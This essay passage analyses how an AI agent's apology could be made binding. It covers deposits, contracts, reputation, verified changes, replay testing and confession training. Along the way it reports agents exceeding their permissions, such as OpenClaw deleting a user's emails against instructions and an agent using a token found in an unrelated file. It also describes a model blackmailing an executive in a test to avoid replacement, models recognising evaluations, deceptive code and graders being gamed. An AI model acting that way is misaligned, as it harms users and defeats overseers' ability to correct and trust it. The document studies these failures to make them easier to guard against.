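### The operator pays, but the model acts

Although a language model loses nothing when its operator forfeits a deposit, the deposit can still change the agent's behaviour because the operator controls the agent's permissions and supervision. In the earlier example, each detected breach costs the operator 400, counting the lost relationship. If the agent causes a breach in 10% of periods and users detect a quarter of these, the operator's average loss is 10 per period. A confirmation step that reduces breaches to 2% of periods cuts the average loss to 2,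 so the operator should add it if it costs less than 8 per period. If every safeguard costs more than it saves, the operator will accept the losses and leave the agent's mistakes uncorrected.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents should deposit computing resources and forfeit them after a breach. Somebody still has to buy those resources and would bear the financial loss, although forfeiting them sounds more like a punishment for the agent itself. The threat of losing them would influence the model directly only if the model chose its actions partly to keep them.

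A rich operator may treat the deposit as the price of misbehaving when it gains something other than money from repeating the offence, such as convenience or prestige. If the gain is money, wealth makes no difference, because the operator compares one sum with another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives an example in which money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. Suppose the non-monetary gain from an offence is worth $100 to an ordinary operator. With no relationship to lose and a 25% chance of detection, a deposit of $400 would deter that operator, but one that cares a hundredth as much about money would need to deposit $40,000. Requiring this from everyone would shut out smaller operators. For a rich operator, losing access to users may be a better deterrent, provided it cannot buy the access back.

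Insurance can weaken the incentive further. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for companies sued over mistakes by their AI tools. Victims benefit because they can be compensated even if the operator has no money. But if every operator pays the same premium, an operator saves nothing by adding a confirmation step. The insurer has to charge careful operators less or refuse to cover careless ones, so it has to measure how often each operator's agents fail.

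### Contracts between agents

Agents could agree on penalties among themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting language-model agents to cooperate: repeating the game, giving players reputations, letting them hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments that depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Repetition was much less effective when partners kept changing.

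A simple contract shows why payments help. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and needs to trust only whoever enforces the payment, not the other player.

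Current agents are not always good at negotiating such terms. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents usually reached deals that benefited both sides when outcomes were predictable, but only 3 of 9 model pairings did so in one setting where chance played a large part. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports poor performance in asymmetric settings, which may be a problem for apologies, since one side has harmed the other.

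The terms also need to specify what the agent will do, not just what it won't. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models a game in which players can promise to cooperate and then leave for a small guaranteed payoff. This option made players more willing to promise, but many then left. Rewarding only those who stayed and cooperated produced more cooperation than rewarding everyone who did not defect, because under the looser rule players could promise, leave and still collect the reward. Similarly, an agent could keep a promise never to delete another database by refusing all database work.

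### Reputation under a disposable name

A bad record deters misconduct only if its owner has to keep it. Friedman and Resnick modelled a large community in which strangers meet in random pairs, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and can look up each other's past. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim loses 1. If names are permanent, everyone can safely trust newcomers, because anyone who defects against them will face defection in the next round. If players can change names freely, one can defect, gain 2 and return under a new name as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

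A community can prevent players from cheating and then changing names by treating newcomers badly. Veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a record. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again, but honest newcomers have to go through it too. If 10% of players leave and are replaced each round, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have earned. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large community does substantially better. Someone dealing with an unknown agent therefore has good reason to be wary of its apology, even if most unknown agents are honest.

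They also suggest that a trusted intermediary could avoid the loss by giving each person a single identifier for a given community, using encryption so that not even the intermediary knows which identifier belongs to whom. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one identifier per operator, because an operator can create any number of agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. Users could then check the recorded version to see whether a new model had replaced the one that made a promise.

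Existing registries fall well short of making an AI's apology binding through reputation. Xiong and colleagues studied more than 170,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file listing a service that others could contact. Each agent's identity is a transferable token, so an operator can sell a good record to someone else. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate them from there.

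A single top rating typically cost between 0.27 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain, and was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated groups, because their accounts traced back to a shared source of funds. That method could also catch some unrelated users, but other evidence supports this finding. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no proof that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

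A reputation for honesty can tempt an agent to cheat, because clients then entrust more to the agent. Gatta and colleagues compare the value of staying honest with what the agent could steal at once. In their main numerical example, an honest agent earns 6% of the business it handles each period, while a dishonest one can take 70% once. If income next period is worth 90% as much as income now, honest work is worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9), or 60% of one period's business, so stealing is more profitable. If the figure is 95%, honest work is worth 120%, so staying honest is more profitable.

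A deposit of 20% of the business handled would reduce what the operator gains by stealing from 70% of that business to 50%. But the operator can't use the deposit while it is locked up. If this costs 2% of the deposit per period, honest work is worth 56% in the more impatient case, so the deposit is enough to deter stealing. If it costs 6%, honest work is worth only 48%, and stealing is still more profitable.

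### A public promise without an enforcer

Deposits and penalties require someone to hold or collect the money. Han and colleagues assumed in their model that the agreed penalty could be enforced. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) replaced the enforcer with reputation. They simulated 100 players who met in random pairs. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by more. Before playing, each player decided whether to offer a promise to cooperate. If both offered, the joint promise became public, and making it slightly lowered both players' payoffs. Everyone then gave a good reputation to players who kept the promise and a bad one to those who broke it. Nobody judged players who had made no joint promise.

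The most successful players promised only to partners they considered good, and cooperated only when both had promised. When observers misread one action in a hundred, more than 70% of actions were cooperative for almost all benefits greater than the combined costs of cooperating and promising. With a benefit of 5.5 and a promise that cost 1, two players who kept their word gained 3.5 each. With a benefit of 1.5, they would have lost 0.5 each, and cooperation collapsed.

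Judging players only on joint promises avoids a common problem with reputation. If observers condemn every defection, a player who refuses to help a known cheat may look bad to someone who thinks well of the cheat. Under the joint-promise rule, the player can avoid being judged by declining to promise.

Fakers never disappeared. The most successful ones promised only to partners with good reputations, then defected. When the benefit was very large, players who trusted everyone became more common, fakers exploited them, and cooperation fell somewhat.

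A chatbot's apology in a private conversation has little in common with these promises, because nobody else sees it and the user has promised nothing in return. The model assumes that everyone sees every interaction and that players keep their names. Players start with a good reputation, so a faker who could return under a new name would be trusted every time. An honest player whom nobody trusts can also get stuck with a bad reputation, because they cannot make the joint promise that would restore it. A deposit could help by giving a partner a reason to cooperate before trust has returned.

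### When liability discourages admissions

Penalties for breaches may make operators less willing to admit them. Suppose an operator would lose a deposit of 280 and a relationship worth 120 if users learned of an accident. It loses all 400 if it admits the accident, but only 100 on average if it hides it, because users detect only a quarter of accidents.

Doctors have a similar reason to stay quiet after a medical error. Most US states have passed laws that prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, though many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. In 2011 Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that such laws could speed up settlements, and that time and payments fell most in cases of severe harm. A 2019 study by Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, however, used an insurer's claims records covering 90% of US doctors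 in one specialty and found that the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery. The laws made no substantial difference among surgeons.

A patient may first learn from an apology that something went wrong, and can then look for other evidence even if the law protects the apology itself. Both studies measured claims and payments, so they do not show whether the laws led doctors to apologise more.

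An operator has a stronger reason to admit a breach if admitting it costs less than hiding it. But the charge must still exceed the 100 the operator could gain by repeating the breach deliberately. With a deposit of 280, hiding a breach costs 100 on average, so no charge can meet both conditions. With a deposit of 480, hiding a breach costs 150 on average, so the user could charge 120 for a promptly reported breach and continue the relationship. The operator would then do better to report accidental breaches than to hide them, and would lose by committing deliberate ones.

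This would raise the operator's costs for a reliable agent from 4.2 to 7.2 per period, with 2.4 paid for accidents and 4.8 lost to false accusations. In return, the user would hear about every accident the operator knew of, instead of detecting only one in four.

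## Can a verified change to the system make an AI's apology binding?

A deposit works only if the operator responds by making the agent behave better. The operator can also change the agent first and let the harmed party check the change. "It won't happen again" is then a testable claim about a repair.

### From a note in memory to new weights

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI safety, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her main inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the earlier conversation to save space, a process called compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent deleted more than 200 emails while she typed orders for it to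 stop.

When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent said that it did and had violated it. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent also said it had added a hard rule to its memory (show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute) and wrote, "I'm sorry. It won't happen again." If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent may have "remembered" it only because Yue had just repeated it in her question. The new rule is a real change, but like the original instruction, it is text that the software has to load and the model has to follow.

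| Change | Who can undo it | Can the agent act against it? | What the harmed party can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in memory | The agent, its user, or software that shortens the memory | Yes | Whether the note exists and the agent loads it |
| Standing instruction | The operator | Yes | The wording, if the operator shows it |
| Permission removed | The operator | Only by another route | Whether a harmless attempt fails |
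| Retraining | The developer | Yes, though it should do so less often | How the new version behaves in tests |

A standing instruction is harder to lose than a note, because the operator's software adds it to every request, including those after compaction. The model can still ignore it. The PocketOS agent guessed despite an instruction never to guess, and quoted that instruction when it explained what it had done.

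Removing a permission works regardless of what the model remembers. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent could have done the job without permission to delete her email. She could check this change in a minute by telling the agent to delete a worthless message. But removing one permission may not be enough, because the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. The operator can also restore the permission in seconds, perhaps because approving every deletion has become tedious.

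Retraining is the hardest of the four to undo, and it affects every copy that runs the new weights. But it only makes an act less likely, not impossible, so the agent can get around it more easily than a missing permission. A user can't tell from the weights what has changed, and the company's announcement doesn't prove that anything has, as shown by the update that Pareek and colleagues invented.

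A victim who is not the agent's user can check even less. In February 2026 another OpenClaw agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, whom it accused of keeping its code out of the open-source project matplotlib. It later posted an apology, but the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the agent seemed to be "still running riot" across other projects, and that it was unclear whether its owner was paying attention. Shambaugh could read the agent's posts but not its memory, instructions or permissions, so he could judge the apology only by the agent's later conduct.

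### An apology that resets priorities

For most language-model agents, writing an apology and changing the agent are separate steps, and the change may never happen. In a 2023 paper, Harland and colleagues combined the two in a framework called Act-Assess-Apologise. They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards. The robot has to collect rubbish in a living room and return home. It loses points if it leaves a table out of place or runs over the cat's tail, and the room's layout prevents it from finishing the job without doing at least one of these.

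After each action, the robot checks whether the user is upset. If so, it looks through a list of possible harms for one that has just occurred. For example, if the user became upset at the same step that the robot ran over the cat's tail, the robot treats that as the cause. It then fills in a template that acknowledges the user's reaction, names the cause and describes how it will avoid the problem in future. At the same time, it changes its priorities to match.

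The priorities are minimum scores, one for each objective. The robot first tries to meet all the minimums, then gets as many points as it can. In a simplified version of one room, it has two routes.

| | Task | Table | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 47 | 0 | −50 |
| Long route | 35 | −50 | 0 |
| Minimum before the apology | 35 | −50 | −50 |
| Minimum after apologising for the cat | −1,000 | −50 | 0 |

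Before the apology, both routes meet every minimum, so the robot takes the short one for its higher task score. Afterwards, only the long route meets the minimum for the cat. The robot learns nothing new at this point, because the apology selects a different one of the several behaviors it had already learned.

Harland and colleagues trained ten robots for each of two rooms and started each from eight different sets of priorities. In the second room, when the user cared only about the cat, robots starting from six of the eight sets disturbed the cat in every episode before the apology stage. Each then apologised exactly once, and none disturbed the cat in the episodes recorded afterwards. They displaced the table instead, which this user did not mind.

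In the first room, the change often led robots that apologised for moving the table to stop collecting the rubbish at all, and task completion fell by up to 70 percentage points. Harland and colleagues consider this desirable where harm would be serious, but a user who wanted the room cleaned might disagree.

When the user cared about both the table and the cat, the robots in the second room apologised 800 times, the maximum possible, and 99% of these apologies were accurate. But the robots still disturbed the cat in almost every episode. Under the template, a robot that has already given an objective priority says that it cannot improve further, so the user knows to expect the same behaviour again. In their later review, Harland and colleagues distinguish apologies that change the offender's behaviour to match the victim's expectations from those that change the expectations to match the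 behaviour, and the 800 apologies could change only the user's expectations.

The test was easy in other respects, because the simulated user showed displeasure perfectly and only for reasons on the robot's list. A user of a language-model agent may be annoyed about something else, or may not have noticed the harm yet. "Be more careful" also does not correspond to any single minimum score. The framework's main advantage is that the event that triggers the apology also changes the setting that controls later actions, and an engineer can read that setting.

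### Replaying the mistake

An operator can repeatedly test a changed AI agent in the situation where it made its mistake. The operator restores the files, instructions and permissions as they stood just before the mistake, runs the changed agent, and then starts again from the same point. Because each run begins with the same memory, the agent cannot learn from earlier runs how to pass. Nobody can test Taylor, the café server, this way, because Taylor would remember the spill when carrying the same cup past the same phone again.

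Suppose the changed agent still makes the mistake with probability *r* each time. The chance of 300 independent runs without a repeat is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% if *r* is 1% and lower if *r* is higher. A clean record of 300 runs would therefore be surprising unless *r* was below about 1%. Statisticians call this limit the 95% upper bound. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, except when there are very few.

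| Runs without a repeat | 95% upper bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single repeat in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. Ufeoshi and colleagues ran each situation ten times, which was enough to compare the models but provides little evidence about a rare failure in any one situation.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm and how often the situation arises. An agent that faces the same situation 100 times, with a 1% risk each time, has a 63% chance of repeating the mistake at least once. That may be tolerable if the mistake is misfiling an email, but a company that has lost its database would want thousands more runs.

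The operator should also replay the unchanged agent. If the old version makes the mistake in 40% of runs and the new one in none of 300, the change has worked in that situation. If the old version makes it in only 0.5% of runs, it would have a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without the mistake, even with no change.

The calculation requires independent runs, so even a large number of runs can amount to a small sample. The robots that stopped disturbing the cat completed 600 clean episodes, but there were only ten separately trained robots, and a robot largely repeats itself when exploration is switched off. Similarly, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 runs of each of six versions of a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing a company's assistant, can blackmail an executive to avoid being restricted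 or replaced. If all 300 runs had been clean, they would have been good evidence about those six versions. But if the six were a random sample of such situations, up to 39% of other situations could still have triggered blackmail.

A model that can tell it is being tested creates a worse problem. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used an early snapshot of the model because the finished one was too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail anyone in this scenario. The early snapshot blackmailed someone in 22% of runs of one version. Replaying the scenario on the finished model would show no blackmail however many times anyone ran it, but this would be little evidence of how the model would behave in a real office.

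The evidence weakens in proportion to the share of replays the model recognises as tests. If a model recognises 270 of 300 replays and behaves well in those only for that reason, only the other 30 are informative, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Operators can make a replay harder to recognise by using the original records instead of invented ones. They can't make it perfectly realistic, because really deleting a customer's data would repeat the harm, and a simulated deletion may contain clues that it is a test.

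An operator might also adjust the agent after each failed series of tests and report only the series that passed. The harmed party can guard against this by choosing some of the test variations and keeping them secret until the operator has finished changing the agent. The result holds only for the version of the model, the instructions and the permissions that were tested.

### Promises in readable code

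Replays sample what an agent does. Reading the rule that produces its next move would be even better. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who submit computer programs to play for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once, and A submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

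| What B submits | What A's program does | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | 2 |
| "Always defect" | Defects | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | Defects | 0 |

B's best choice is to submit the same program, and so is A's. Both therefore cooperate, even though they play only one round and neither has posted a deposit. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. A player that had defected earlier could submit the program in place of an apology, and its partner would not have to judge whether the player was sincere, because the program's text determines the move.

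Requiring identical text is brittle, since one extra space makes two programs different. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes this requirement by having programs prove things about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, which searches for a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. If the limit is high enough, two copies of this program both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Results like this make even short programs hard to judge by eye. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that designs with full sight of each other can cooperate when a reader would expect them to defect.

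This scheme is hard to apply to a neural network. Two agents could confirm that they run the same weights file, but the file contains no explicit rule such as "cooperate with a copy". Nobody knows how to prove from a large model's billions of weights what it will do next, and its move also depends on its prompt and on chance. Mistral often exploited a copy of itself, apologised and then defected again.

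Companies also tend to keep their models' weights private. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents may be able to question another model without seeing inside it, or may know only that they belong to the same model family. In their simulations, programs that knew more about each other sustained more cooperation. The researchers warn that agents whose job is to check each other could use the same knowledge to collude.

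But language models can write short programs that others can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

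The researchers next had agents running the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs designed to mislead, but did not score much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated which types would spread in the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers won.

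These results are encouraging about reading honest code but less so about reading deceptive code, because none of the 239 strategies was written to fool a reader. As the games went on, the agents also relied less on reading code and responded more to how their opponents had played.

For an agent that has deleted a database, the verified change might be a short program that blocks any deletion a person hasn't approved. A customer could read the program, or pay someone to, but would also need assurance that the operator really runs it and that no deletion can bypass it. Tennenholtz's model assumes this, because its computer runs exactly the programs that the players submit.

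### Looking for guilt inside the model

In Robert Frank's theory, an emotion that restrains the speaker and is hard to fake is a different kind of evidence. A language model can easily produce the words of an apology, but researchers can measure its internal activity far more completely than a person's, so they might find such an emotion there.

To look for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they calculated a characteristic pattern of activity, which they call an emotion vector. The "guilty" vector makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. They tested it with a message from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday.

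The vectors also affect behaviour. In the office scenario, artificially strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent, and strengthening "calm" made it less frequent. This meets part of what Frank's theory requires, because an inner state that changes behaviour is worth detecting whether or not the AI feels it.

Guilt also has to last until the next temptation, and the evidence that it does is much weaker. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text, and the model uses the same vectors for users and fictional characters as for the assistant. A strong "guilty" reading during an apology may show only that the model is writing a guilty speaker's lines, which a reader could already tell from the words.

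Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a more lasting signal. They trained a detector on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or did not mention their emotions. It identified the hidden emotion correctly 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting state could exist in a form that such detectors miss.

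*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence of an agent's own emotion would have to track the agent's operational history, beyond what it has absorbed from human writing about emotions. For guilt, the signal should be stronger when an agent has deleted a database than when it reads about another agent doing so, and it should return when the agent is about to run another deletion. Researchers could then strengthen or weaken the "guilty" vector during replays and count how often the agent repeats the mistake.

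Even an apology that comes with a low "malice" reading could come from a system that will do the same again. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which measures how models represent motives, points out that a reading near zero shows only that one signal is absent. The model may hold the same information in another form.

Even a good signal would stop being hard to fake once someone trained a model to produce it. If a developer rewarded a model for strong guilt readings after mistakes, training might produce the readings without the better conduct. Taking these readings also requires access to the model's internals, so most users would have to trust the operator's report of the result.

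### Training a model to confess

Many people dislike lying, which is one reason their apologies carry some information even when nothing backs them up. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a similar disposition into a model. After the model answers a request, it is told to write a confession that lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainty. A separate model grades the confession only on honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer.

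In one example, a user asked for a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI's method is also meant to remove the incentive to lie. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and keep the reward for the original misbehaviour. Like the sparrow's bib, such a confession carries no penalty for an honest sender.

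OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be one in ten if the model broke instructions in 44% of cases, and half if it did so in 8.8%. OpenAI says nearly all the misses came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed.

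In a further experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool to score both its answers and its confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The result is promising, but the experiment was small, and the result may not hold for a model that can easily invent consistent stories.

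Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 20 of 100 tasks and confesses to 18 of them, and also wrongly confesses in 4 of the 80 tasks where it followed instructions. After a confession, the chance that it broke an instruction is 18/22, or 82%. After a clean report, the chance is 2/78, or about 3%. A user with no other way to check the agent's work therefore learns a great deal about the last task, but the agent will still break its instructions 20% of the time on the next one because, as OpenAI acknowledges, confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

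Trained honesty can therefore replace lying aversion as a reason to trust an AI's account of what it did, but some other mechanism has to improve its future behavior. Trained honesty could reduce what that mechanism requires. For example, a smaller deposit is enough when detection is better, and confessions could improve detection if the operator had to pass them on to the user.

However, penalizing a model for what it confesses could make it less honest. OpenAI's method requires that nothing in a confession count against the model during training. A user who dismisses an agent after a confession doesn't break that rule, because the dismissal comes after training. But if the developer then trains the next version to lose fewer customers, that version could succeed by confessing less.
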